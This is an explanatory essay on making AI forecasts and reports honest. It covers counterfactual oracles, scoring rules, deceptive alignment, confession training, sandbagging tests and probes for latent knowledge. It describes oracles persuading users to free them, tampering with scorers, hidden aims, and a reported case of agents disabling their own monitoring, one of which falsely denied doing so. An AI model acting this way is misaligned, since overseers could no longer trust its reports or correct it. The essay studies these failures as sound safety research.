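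The system would report a set of probabilities, selected by a rule fixed in advance. Heitzig's rule allows for readers who act on any part of the set, or who act as if they had received no answer. The set must contain exactly the probabilities of success that could result, and the system reports the smallest such set. The Knaster–Tarski theorem, a result about ordered collections, guarantees that one exists, because enlarging a set never removes any of the possible reactions to its parts. A weaker rule would require only that the probability of success, once the set is public, lies in the set. The sets containing only 10% and only 90% would both pass, so the system could still choose between them, and "anywhere from 0 to 100%" would always pass.

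In Heitzig's worked example, the startup has a 40% chance of success if the system gives no answer, so the set must include 40%. Announcing 40% would lower the chance to about 31%, so the set must include that too. The founder could then act on 31% alone or on both numbers, which adds more values. The final set contains every value from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%.

This set leaves out 80% and 90%, even though both would be correct if announced, because the process starts at 40% and never gets past the tipping point at 80%. A founder who could have succeeded with a confident forecast therefore hears only discouraging numbers. Heitzig offers a more even-handed variant that must include every fixed point, but it gives a range of 10% to 90%, which is too wide to be much use to her. Either rule stops the system from choosing between the fixed points, though its designer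 still has to decide which rule to use.

An ordinary score can't reliably elicit a set of probabilities, so Heitzig doesn't score the set. A network trained with a proper scoring rule predicts the chance of success after each possible answer, and a separate search computes the set from these predictions. But the founder receives only one answer, so no outcome tests the predictions about the others, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate them. If those predictions are wrong, the reported set may be wrong too, much as a false forecast about an untried treatment can lead the hospital to choose the wrong treatment.

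## Counterfactual oracles

A forecast can change events only if somebody reads it, so a designer can remove the reward for steering events by scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turned this idea into a design called the counterfactual oracle, where an oracle is an AI system whose only action is to answer questions.

Besides skewed forecasts, Armstrong and O'Rourke worry that a very capable oracle might write an answer that persuades its users to release it from their control, if doing so would earn it more reward. As a worst case, they assume that such an answer exists and that the oracle can find it. If the users always switched the oracle off and threw its answer away, the oracle would gain nothing by writing that answer, but it would also be useless.

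### Scoring only unread answers

Each question is a separate episode, which runs as follows.

1. A user asks about something she can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle answers.
3. A random device decides whether to erase the answer, which it does with a small probability.
4. If the device erases the answer, no person ever sees it. An automated system keeps a copy, waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
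5. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then does the user read the answer.

Let o be the answer, F the outcome and S the scoring rule. Let I be 1 if the device erases the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is I × S(F, o). If the device erases the answer with probability ε, the expected reward is ε times the expected score in erased episodes.

The answer can't change ε, because the device acts at random. It can't change F in an erased episode either, because nobody reads it. So the oracle faces the ordinary scoring problem. Its best answer is the one it expects to be right if nobody reads it. For a yes/no question under the Brier score, let q be its credence that the event will happen if nobody reads the answer. Its expected penalty is

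ε[(o − q)² + q(1 − q)].

The uncertainty term q(1 − q) is constant again, so the oracle can't lower it by steering the outcome. The oracle would also get no reward for persuading the user to release it, because she reads its answers only when the reward is already fixed at 0.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point with a diagram whose arrows represent causal influence. In an ordinary question-answering system, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world and another from the world to the reward. The system can increase its reward by influencing the world only if both arrows are present, and a counterfactual oracle always lacks one of them.

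| Episode | Answer affects the world | World affects the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle, user reads the answer | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual oracle, device erases the answer | No | Yes |

### A bank with a 10% chance of failing

Suppose a bank regulator asks the oracle how likely several banks are to fail. Each bank has a 10% chance of failing if she publishes nothing. If she publishes a forecast of 5% or more for a bank, its depositors take it as a warning, some withdraw their money, and the chance rises to 30%.

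| Answer | Chance of failure if she publishes it | Expected Brier penalty if erased | Expected Brier penalty if published and scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10% | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.13 | 0.21 |

If she scored published answers, the oracle would score better by understating the risk than by honestly reporting 30%. Because she scores only erased answers, it scores best by reporting 10%.

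If the device erases 1 answer in 100, she needs about 100,000 episodes to collect 1,000 scored answers, and she reads the other 99,000. The incentive is also weaker, because answering 30% instead of 10% adds 0.04 to the expected penalty in a scored episode but only 0.0004 averaged over all episodes.

She learns how likely a bank is to fail if she publishes nothing, which helps her decide privately which banks to inspect. But if she publishes the 10% forecast, 30% of the banks will fail and her forecast will look badly wrong.

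Armstrong and O'Rourke saw the same gap when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from erased episodes. Its error in those episodes fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. If a company would have earned 6 without a forecast, publishing a forecast of 6 made it earn 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5, the fixed point, would have come true.

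*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) points out that we want warnings about future risks to prove false. In the intensive care unit where every forecast made itself wrong, a counterfactual oracle would put the risk of death at 90%, assuming that staff give no extra care when they see no forecast. Staff who read this forecast would then give extra care, and only 20% of those patients would die. If the device erased 1 forecast in 100, the patients affected would miss the extra care, and about 7 more patients in every 1,000 would die than if staff saw every forecast.

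### Questions from the 2019 contest

Someone has to produce the outcome that the automated system uses for scoring. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure.

In *Contest*, a 2019 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Armstrong offered $1,000 for questions that would be both safe and useful. In one of his own examples, a funder wants to know which research team to fund. She commits to picking two teams at random if the oracle's answer is erased, paying both for a year and comparing their work. She then asks the oracle which team would most consistently beat the others.

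*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* reports that the best entries for this design asked what people would have achieved if they had done difficult work themselves. The winner, Wei Dai, proposed asking the oracle to predict the best posts on an AI safety forum over some future period. After an erasure, software would compare the predicted posts with the real ones. Without an erasure, researchers could read the prediction of their own future work and build on it immediately.

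Commenters pointed out a danger here that doesn't depend on the oracle's incentives. If a hostile AI appeared during the forecast period, it could write posts designed to manipulate the people who had asked the question, and an accurate oracle would reproduce them. If people kept using oracles after an erasure, such messages could be relayed back in stages, from one oracle to another, from decades ahead. One commenter concluded that nobody should use oracles that give long answers. Another thought this too categorical. A partial remedy that came out of the discussion is to stop using oracles after an erasure until the forecast period has passed. This prevents the relay but not a message from within the period.

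*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains why ambitious requests make this worse. An exceptionally strong chess game most likely came from two exceptional human players in 1990, but almost certainly from an AI by 2022. Similarly, if a user asks a predictor for a complete solution to AI alignment written within the next year, the most likely author may be a deceptive AI.

### Shorter answers and imagined erasures

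Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle. Users read all its answers, but it can choose only from a short list that they consider safe, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of companies. It can still make its answers come true, since investors may buy the shares it names. The design therefore works best for questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. Users also can't safely split a long answer between two such oracles unless they can check each part before asking for the next. Two harmless 5-bit messages combine into one of 1,024 possible 10-bit messages, and some of those may be dangerous.

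Holtman keeps the counterfactual question but moves the erasure into the system's planning. The system learns a model of the world, then edits this model so that the people in it always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would be most accurate in that imagined world and shows that answer on the real screen.

Every user can get an answer, but the system must predict how people would react to a blank screen without ever having observed it. Holtman suggests using records of people who received an answer to an unrelated question, since that would have given them as little information as a blank screen. This seems reasonable for a routine question, but less so if a blank screen would alarm people.

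*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) puts the assumption into the question, for example by asking how likely an event is if the answer is immediately deleted. If that assumption contradicts the system's training data, any probability could seem valid, so the paper suggests having a second copy of the system check whether revealing the answer might cause harm. Bengio and colleagues rely instead on training with a fixed dataset and no feedback from deployment.

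### An answer about the wrong world

The oracle's answer assumes that the user never learns it. Heitzig objects that this assumption is false once the user reads the answer, and that the user knew it would be when asking. If the outcome depends on what the user comes to believe, the answer describes a situation the user is not in.

This objection seems decisive for the founder who wants to know her startup's chances once investors have seen the forecast. It matters less when readers have little influence on the outcome, or when the user is deciding whether to intervene and wants to know what would happen if they didn't.

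The regulator could also commit to publishing a standard warning of 10% in every erased episode. The oracle's best answer would then be 30%, and the proof would still hold because the warning doesn't depend on the answer. In this example she could publish the 30% and be right, but she would be endangering banks to train the oracle.

### Keeping erasure random

The oracle must not be able to predict which answers the device will erase. If the device erased only answers about small banks, the reward would not constrain the oracle's answers about large ones.

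Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the design as ordinary training on labelled examples, except that the examples are a random sample of live questions, chosen after the system has answered. Dai quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that if the system can't predict which questions will be chosen, there can be no noticeable difference between the questions it trains on and the rest.

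Erasing the oracle's answer must also not affect the outcome it predicts. Suppose the regulator treats a blank screen as a bad sign and inspects the bank, and the inspection cuts the bank's chance of failure to 4%. The oracle then scores best by answering 4%, which is too low for any bank she would otherwise have left alone.

Finally, the proof assumes that the oracle can't tamper with the automated scorer. Dai thought that storing the answer in a protected system and scoring it with a simple formula would rule out tampering, but began to doubt this after commenters objected. The scorer is a physical machine, and a capable system might try to alter it or the outcome it records. People may also be less likely to notice tampering, because no one reads the answer in the episodes that are scored automatically.

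### Other oracles' answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking another oracle the same question after an erasure. The original oracle might anticipate this, and its best answer would then be a forecast of what happens once people read the other oracle's answer.

A careful user can follow this rule but can't control what others do. Suppose a newspaper has its own counterfactual oracle, with a separate device that also erases 1 answer in 100. When the regulator's device erases an answer, the newspaper still publishes its forecast 99% of the time. If that forecast is 10%, the bank's chance of failure rises to 30%, so the best answer for the regulator's oracle is 29.8%. If the newspaper's oracle is a copy, its answer will also move towards 30%.

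The two oracles are then predicting a world in which people read their forecasts, which the design was meant to prevent. If several forecasts would each come true, the copies could settle on any of them. A commenter on Dai's post described this problem for companies that each build an oracle to predict the stock market. The companies could solve it by sharing one random device, so that all the answers are hidden together, but competitors would have to agree to share it.

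### From the proof to a trained system

As with any incentive guarantee, the proof doesn't show that training will produce a system that gives the best answers. *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, a critique by Michaël Trazzi, describes a practical problem. Scored answers are rare, so the system learns slowly, and people read its answers while it is still mostly guessing. Trazzi worried that it might stumble on a dangerously persuasive message. One reply in the discussion was that the chance of this happening at random is tiny, which seems right for a system that isn't searching for such messages.

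Commenters also discussed the reward of 0 for read answers. It makes no difference in theory because it is the same for every answer, but a learning algorithm that treats those zeros as feedback on its answers has to learn from one informative score for every 99 uninformative ones. Skipping the update after a read answer avoids this.

Christiano raised a broader objection in the contest thread. Armstrong had argued that a system that seeks reward won't manipulate, because manipulation doesn't raise its reward. Christiano wanted an argument that training will select a model that doesn't manipulate. For example, a system might have learned to seek high scores in future episodes too, and it could then gain by persuading a reader today even though today's reward is fixed. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* therefore distinguishes predicting a world in which no one reads the prediction from considering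 only the current episode.

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a counterfactual oracle trained on real questions from people who used its answers. The experiment with 26 fictional companies is only a demonstration. But scoring answers that nobody has acted on is common. For example, Turtel and colleagues trained a model on news events that had already resolved, so every question was like an erased episode. Drawing the scored questions at random from a system in live use is still untested.

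## Why an honest optimum does not make an honest model

A proof that honesty earns the highest score is informative about a trained model only if training brings the model close to that score. Trained models rarely reach it exactly, and the shortfall could come from a slight inaccuracy in every answer, which hardly matters, or from serious lies in a few answers.

### A low average can hide a large lie

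Suppose a model's average Brier regret (the squared gap between report and credence) is 0.001 per question. That is small, about a twentieth of the improvement that Turtel and colleagues got from training their forecasting model. Any of these patterns would produce it:

| How the model misreports | Regret on each misreported question | Share of questions misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Off by about 3 percentage points | 0.001 | All |
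| Reports 90% when its credence is 70% | 0.04 | 1 in 40 |
| Reports 97% when its credence is 3% | 0.88 | 1 in 884 |
| Reports 100% when its credence is 0% | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

The first pattern would make little difference to the engineer who checks bridge designs. The third could be disastrous, because the one question in 884 might be about the only design the model recognises as unsound. The logarithmic score helps somewhat, because the same average regret then allows a report of 97% at a credence of 3% on only about 1 question in 3,300.

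She would also struggle to notice the shortfall in her records, because chance changes scores by much more than this. If the model's credence were 0.7 on every question, she would need about 130,000 scored answers to distinguish a 0.001 rise in the average penalty from chance (at two standard errors), even if she knew what an honest model would score.

Such a lie on a training question brings a large penalty, so training can correct it if similar questions keep coming up and the model sometimes answers them honestly. But the training algorithm GRPO only compares a model's answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing if they all contain the same false report. With eight answers per question and a 1% chance that each is honest, 92% of questions would have no honest answer to reinforce.

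The engineer can increase the penalty for these lies by adding unsound designs to the training set. If half the questions were about designs the model thought 3% likely to be sound, reporting 97% on all of them would worsen its score by an average of 0.44. But to do this, she has to know in advance which questions matter and have their answers.

### What training selects and what a model pursues

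A model could also get the best possible score on every training question without having honesty as its aim. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised for from what, if anything, it optimises for. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that do well on an objective represented inside it. By this definition, the person who designed a bottle cap to keep water in the bottle was an optimiser, but the cap isn't.

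A training algorithm is an optimiser, and the network it produces may be one too. If so, the network's objective is one that produced good results in training, which can differ from the objective the programmers wrote down. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that is rewarded for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might go to the door or, just as competently, to something red, because both dispositions earned full reward in training.

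Outer alignment is the match between the programmers' intentions and the written objective, and inner alignment is the match between the written objective and the system's own objective. A strictly proper scoring rule contributes to outer alignment, but it doesn't determine what the trained system will pursue.

The 2019 paper offers mostly conceptual evidence. It compares training with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who sometimes choose not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues say that the analogy wouldn't survive close scrutiny and that the conditions under which training produces optimisers are poorly understood.

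Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that we shouldn't expect trained systems to pursue reward. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the reward, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Even if the robot later learns what the button does, its training has never reinforced pressing the button or thinking about reward, so it has no obvious reason to seize the button.

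Turner argues that training a system for high reward need not make it want reward, because training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, for example, training that selects for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red things.

This is still disputed. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection by the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner has since limited the essay's claims to one family of training methods, and acknowledges not having analysed models that learn from text before they receive any rewards. This gap matters because language models are trained on text about rewards, tests and graders before any of their answers is scored. On Turner's own account, thoughts about reward can become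 a motive if they are present when reward arrives.

If Turner is right, there is less reason to fear that a counterfactual oracle will tamper with its scorer, since it wouldn't be trying to get a high score. But we also can't infer that a model will be honest because honesty pays. Several kinds of model could give the same answers in training:

| What the model pursues | When it expects an answer to be scored | When it doesn't |
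|---|---|---|
| Reporting its credence | Honest | Honest |
| A high score | Honest | No incentive to be honest |
| Another aim, which training might change | Honest, to protect the aim | Whatever serves the aim |

In the last case, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, the system understands the training objective well enough to pursue it as a means to a different goal.

### Whether steady pressure leaves room for other aims

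An optimist could reply that training would gradually eliminate such a model. A model with a hidden aim has to work out whether each answer will be scored, and then what an honest model would say. This takes up capacity, and any mistake lowers its score. A model that reports its credence avoids the extra work, so over millions of answers training should favour it.

Scoring puts some pressure against a hidden aim, but the pressure may be weak. Suppose a model with a hidden aim tells a complete lie once in 10,000 scored answers. These lies give it an average regret of 0.0001, the same as that of an honest model whose reports are all wrong by 1 percentage point. If the model with the hidden aim were also slightly better at arithmetic, training could select it. If it never lied in a scored answer, the hidden aim would not lower its score.

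A better argument for optimism is that a model may learn to report its credence before it can recognise when it is being scored, and the habit may then stick. Turner expects systems to aim first at something that has regularly accompanied reward, and to avoid changing that aim later. But a bad aim that formed early would persist for the same reason.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's experiments on how far good behaviour carries over from training in Claude models. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra training on different sets of example conversations, then measured how often it misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

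| Extra training | Tokens (millions) | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | about 30 | about 3% |
| More dilemmas with explanations | about 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test result but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, so the test became less informative. The model trained on the advice conversations, which looked much less like the test, had the best overall result on an audit. Training can therefore carry over to new situations, but a low rate of misbehaviour in situations like the training examples is weak evidence that it has.

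Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Afterwards, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. Scoring rules are designed for a single reporter with a single credence. If a model can answer as more than one character, training with such a rule may make one character's reports honest without changing another's.

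*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results. AI agents devised training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception. The best methods also reduced failures on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already knew how to measure these failures, and the lies that matter most here are ones nobody has thought to test for.

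In late 2025, Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, is less reassuring in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions AI systems that tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes a cover-up harder to spot by reading their reasoning.

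### Rewarding confessions

Developers could apply pressure for honesty to far more answers if they had an honest report to score on every task. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to get one. After the model has finished its ordinary answer, the system asks it for a second output, the confession, which has three parts:

1. a list of the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed;
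2. an assessment of whether it followed each one;
3. any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

A separate judge model scores only the confession, for completeness and accuracy. The score has no effect on the reward for the ordinary answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes a word count after each sentence, and some of the counts are wrong, which helps to fool a judge that is bad at counting. In its confession, the model admits that it did not meet the requirement.

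The judge has no ground truth about whether the model followed its instructions, so it too can be fooled. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why honesty may still earn more reward. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while cheating has a 50% chance. Cheating then has the higher expected reward. But once the model has cheated, it can easily show how. If the judge would accept a false denial half the time and a documented admission more than half the time, the admission has the higher expected reward.

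This incentive guarantee also requires the judge to be more likely to accept an honest confession than a dishonest one. That is plausible when a cheat leaves traces in the code, but less so when the judge can't check the admission, for example because it concerns the model's reasons.

OpenAI tested the argument by training a model against a deliberately weak judge, which scored both the ordinary answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its ordinary answers, so the judge became worse at detecting failures. Yet the confessions became more accurate, and eventually the model admitted nearly every failure. This result supports the argument in the case of tasks with word counts, where failures are easy to demonstrate.

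OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and ran it on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and didn't admit it in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so the share of breaches it failed to admit depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be 11% if the model broke them in 40% of cases, and 44% if it broke them in 10%.

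According to OpenAI, almost all of these omissions happened because the model was confused, for instance by an ambiguous instruction. If so, the confessions were honest but inaccurate. That seems likely in many cases, but to confirm it, researchers would need to know what the model believed, which is what confessions are meant to help them find out.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. After training, a model that had misbehaved was much more likely to admit that it had failed an objective, instead of saying it was unsure. Training changed little when the model hadn't misbehaved, because its confessions in those cases were already mostly accurate.

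The exception was a test for sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. The model reads that its developers won't deploy it if it scores above 50%, and may then give wrong answers on purpose. After training, confessions on this test appeared to get worse. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid exceeding the threshold. A developer reading such a confession would learn about the errors but not the motive behind them, which is more worrying.

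A model may also confess honestly to everything on the list and leave out something that nobody thought to ask about. Its written reasoning can reveal what the confession left out. In many of Barak and colleagues' comparisons, a monitor that used confessions did worse than one that read the reasoning, although confessions improved monitoring in some cases. Many of these tests measured the influence of a hint or bias, which confessions are not designed to report. Confessions still worked when the model had no written reasoning, so they could become more useful if models' reasoning gets harder to read.

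OpenAI ran these experiments on a small scale and calls them a proof of concept. Barak and colleagues hope to add confessions to all of the company's reinforcement learning tasks, since the judge doesn't need correct answers. Training would then reward honesty much more consistently than if it scored only resolvable questions, though the quality of that reward would depend on the judge.

### An agent's false denial

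In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents weakened its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent had been told not to send messages while searching through old Slack conversations, and it took this as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. Another agent was moving a program to a new system and removed its monitoring to match a reference version. It then "falsely claimed to the user that it had not removed the monitor".

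Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, so they are unlikely to have simply overlooked them. The second agent might still have lost track of what it had done by the time it replied. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour could be a harmless kind of excessive persistence, but said it had no "satisfying explanation".

The false claim appeared in an ordinary reply to a user, where confession training doesn't reward honesty. A confession might have exposed the lie, but only if someone had asked for one and read it before relying on the reply.

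### Paying a finished model to disclose

A confession can't reduce the model's reward for its ordinary answer, but developers who learn from it that the model has a hidden aim will probably retrain the model. If the model prioritizes that aim over its reward, it has a reason not to confess.

Some researchers have therefore proposed offering models something in return for disclosure. Unlike a training reward, which can shape a model that wants nothing and doesn't know the reward exists, an offer doesn't change the model's weights. It works only if the model wants what is offered and believes the promise, as with a payment to a human forecaster.

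The case for such deals is that an early AI system with a hidden aim may have little chance of achieving it. Suppose it thinks that hiding gives it a 2% chance of an outcome it values at 100 units, and that disclosing would forfeit that chance. Hiding is then worth 2 units to it. If developers offer it something it values at 10 units, it does better by disclosing as long as it thinks they are more than 20% likely to keep their word. The less it trusts the developers, the more they have to offer.

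In May 2025, researchers asked several models, five times each, whether they were misaligned, and promised a share of a $100 prize pool for evidence. Each model could choose how the researchers would spend its share. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, among others, answered that they were not misaligned or knew of no evidence that they were. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported problems in all five attempts, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in one.

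The problems were minor and familiar, such as making up facts or producing biased text when prompted. The researchers rewarded the models anyway, partly to build a record of keeping promises to AI systems. They donated to AI safety research for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran a stereotype test that Gemini 2.0 Flash had requested.

The payment rule did not make honesty the best policy, because a model received nothing for answering "no". A model trying to earn the money therefore had an incentive to answer "yes" whatever it believed. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it could invent a problem to collect the reward. Paying more for better evidence reduces this incentive but also rewards persuasive writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited its own wish to win the prize as evidence of subtle scheming.

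The lack of serious disclosures is also weak evidence about the models. They may have had nothing to disclose, no interest in the money or no trust in the offer. Researchers could learn more by training a model to hide a particular aim, then checking whether the offer makes it more likely to reveal that aim.

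## From questions that can be checked to questions that cannot

A question is resolvable if its answer becomes known, so that someone can score a report on it. A question can be unresolvable for three reasons:

- Nobody ever observes the answer. If the engineer adds steel to a bridge, she never learns whether the original design would have held.
- The answer comes too late. By the time she knows whether the bridge has lasted 120 years, the model that made the forecast is long gone.
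- The evaluator can't work out the answer, even with all the evidence in front of her. For example, she may not be able to follow the calculations for a new kind of bridge.

Other questions are resolvable but expensive to check, and for those a designer can use random audits.

### Random audits

Suppose the engineer can test only 1 design in 100, chosen at random after the model has answered. As with the counterfactual oracle, this divides every expected penalty by 100, so the honest report is still uniquely best. But reporting 90% when its credence is 70% now adds only 0.0004 to the model's expected Brier penalty, instead of 0.04.

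A weaker incentive matters if something else rewards the lie. Suppose pleasing the client adds 0.001 to the model's reward whenever it says 90% instead of 70%. Lying then gives the model more reward on average than honesty. To reverse this, she can audit more than 1 design in 40 or multiply every audited penalty by 100. The larger penalties restore the full 0.04 on average but make the training signal much noisier.

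The result changes if the model can predict which questions she will score. Suppose 1 design in 100 is a standard girder bridge, she tests all of these and no other designs, and the model has learned this.

| Question | Chance that she scores it | Added penalty for reporting 90% at credence 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Any design, under random audits | 1 in 100 | 0.0004 |
| Standard girder bridge, if she tests only those | 1 | 0.04 |
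| Any other design, if she tests only girder bridges | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over all designs, the penalty for lying is 0.0004 under both policies. But under the second policy the model has no incentive to be honest about 99 designs in 100.

Random audits work only for questions she could resolve if she paid to. If the device picks a forecast about the next 120 years, she has no outcome to score it against. If she skips it and draws again, the audits are no longer random, and the model can learn that she never scores long-range forecasts.

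### Knowledge that the developers lack

A capable model may know things that its developers can't check. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a model to report what it knows honestly, even when developers can't check its answers.

"Latent" here means hidden from the person who asks. Friedl and colleagues give two examples. Neptune was latent for astronomers, who could only infer its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. In the other example, a drone sends its operator the same laser measurements that it uses to navigate. Unlike the astronomers, who needed a better instrument, the operator already has all the data but can't interpret it.

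Friedl and colleagues analyse the problem with causal diagrams like those that Everitt and colleagues used for counterfactual oracles. Their argument has five premises.

1. An arrow from a fact to the model's answer means that the model observes that fact.
2. The reward can depend directly only on what the developers observe. If the developers of a weather model have readings for temperature, rain and wind but not for sunshine, no arrow runs from sunshine to the reward.
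3. An honest answer is the one that the model considers most probable, given what it observes.
4. The model is robustly capable, meaning that it earns the highest possible expected reward in every situation that training covers.
5. The model and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so a question means the same thing to both.

Their first theorem gives conditions under which honest answers are also true. It relies on an earlier result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who showed that a system must have learned a nearly correct causal model of its environment if it loses little reward under a wide range of changes to that environment. If the evidence settles a question, a perfectly correct model gives the true answer a probability of 1, and a nearly correct one gives it more than one half, so the system's best guess is right. The proof assumes that the answer affects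 nothing except the reward, much as ordinary scoring rules assume that a report doesn't affect the outcome.

### When the model can predict the evaluator's mistakes

Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or flawed, and a model earns one point whenever its verdict matches the label. The model is 95% sure that one piece is flawed.

If the engineer mislabels 10% of cases at random, the model's expected score is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86 points for saying "flawed" and 0.14 for saying "correct", so the honest answer still scores higher. But suppose she regularly overlooks this kind of flaw, and the model assigns a 90% probability to her labeling the code "correct". Its expected score is then 0.9 points for saying "correct" and 0.1 for the honest answer.

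Friedl and colleagues call an evaluator's mistake learnable if the model's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable model is dishonest. Such a model becomes an evaluation simulator, which gives the answers the evaluator would judge correct. Christiano, Cotra and Xu called this a human simulator.

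The impossibility theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training. Honest models and evaluation simulators then earn the same rewards and differ only outside training. For example, given code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find, an honest model outputs "flawed" and an evaluation simulator outputs "correct". If training does not favor one of two equally capable models over the other, it may produce either one.

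The theorem assumes that training is indifferent between two models, which Friedl and colleagues take to mean that, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Under that assumption, a perfect record in training can't rule out the evaluation simulator, though the theorem doesn't give the simulator a probability. If developers have some other reason to think that training favours honest models, the theorem doesn't apply.

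Developers could respond by adding harder training examples, such as code with planted flaws too subtle for an engineer to find without the answer key. Rewarding the model for finding these flaws would penalise a model that reports what an unaided engineer would say, but not one that reports what people with the answer key would say, because the developers still use the key to assign the reward. The second model would differ from an honest one only on flaws that nobody planted and no human can find, which are the ones the developers most want to hear about.

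### What could break the tie

Simplicity is one factor that could lead training to produce an honest model rather than an evaluation simulator. The simulator has to model the evaluator as well as the code, while the honest model needs only its own view of the code. If training favours simpler solutions, it should favour honesty.

However, language models learn from human writing before any developer rewards their answers, so they may already have a good model of what a competent person would conclude. An honest model has to translate its own concepts into the terms of the question, which could be complicated if it understands the subject differently from people. (Friedl and colleagues set this difficulty aside with their fifth premise.) So it is hard to say in advance which disposition is simpler, and the answer may differ between subjects.

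Developers could also change the system's architecture, for example by hiding the evaluator's identity from the model. This would prevent the model from tailoring answers to one person, but it could still report what a typical expert would say. Friedl and colleagues note that their results also apply to systems that aren't agents, such as the predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose.

The most direct option is to look inside the model. Researchers often do this with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers inside the network while it processes a text. If a probe could detect the model's beliefs, developers could compare them with its reports.

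The same ambiguity can arise here. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied probes in a game where a model learned from rewards to be truthful in some contexts and deceptive in others. In the truthful contexts, the correct answer and the model's output always match, so a probe trained only on those contexts could have learned to read either. When the model deceived, such probes still tracked the truth in the middle layers, but their readings inverted in later layers. Someone who looked only at the later layers might wrongly conclude that the model no longer represented the truth.

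The paper recommends training probes on deceptive examples as well, if labelled ones exist. But labelling an example as deceptive requires knowing the right answer, so this doesn't directly help with questions that nobody can check. Probes trained to tell honest instructions from deceptive ones are not a substitute, because they didn't consistently detect lies. They could tell the instructions apart even in replies that made no claim.

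*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested how well probes trained on one kind of truth work on another in Llama-3.3-70B. It measured them by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained on any one of five types of true and false statements worked well on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on lies told where the usual expectations were inverted scored about 0.28 on the five types, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones.

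A single probe trained on all the kinds of lie together did well on each of them, which suggests that the model has some general representation of truth. But researchers found this probe by using labelled examples of every kind of lie they tested. The representation of sycophantic lying also overlapped more with those of other kinds of truth in base models, which have only learned to predict text, than in models trained further as chat assistants. Training a model to be a useful assistant may therefore make sycophantic lying harder to detect with probes.

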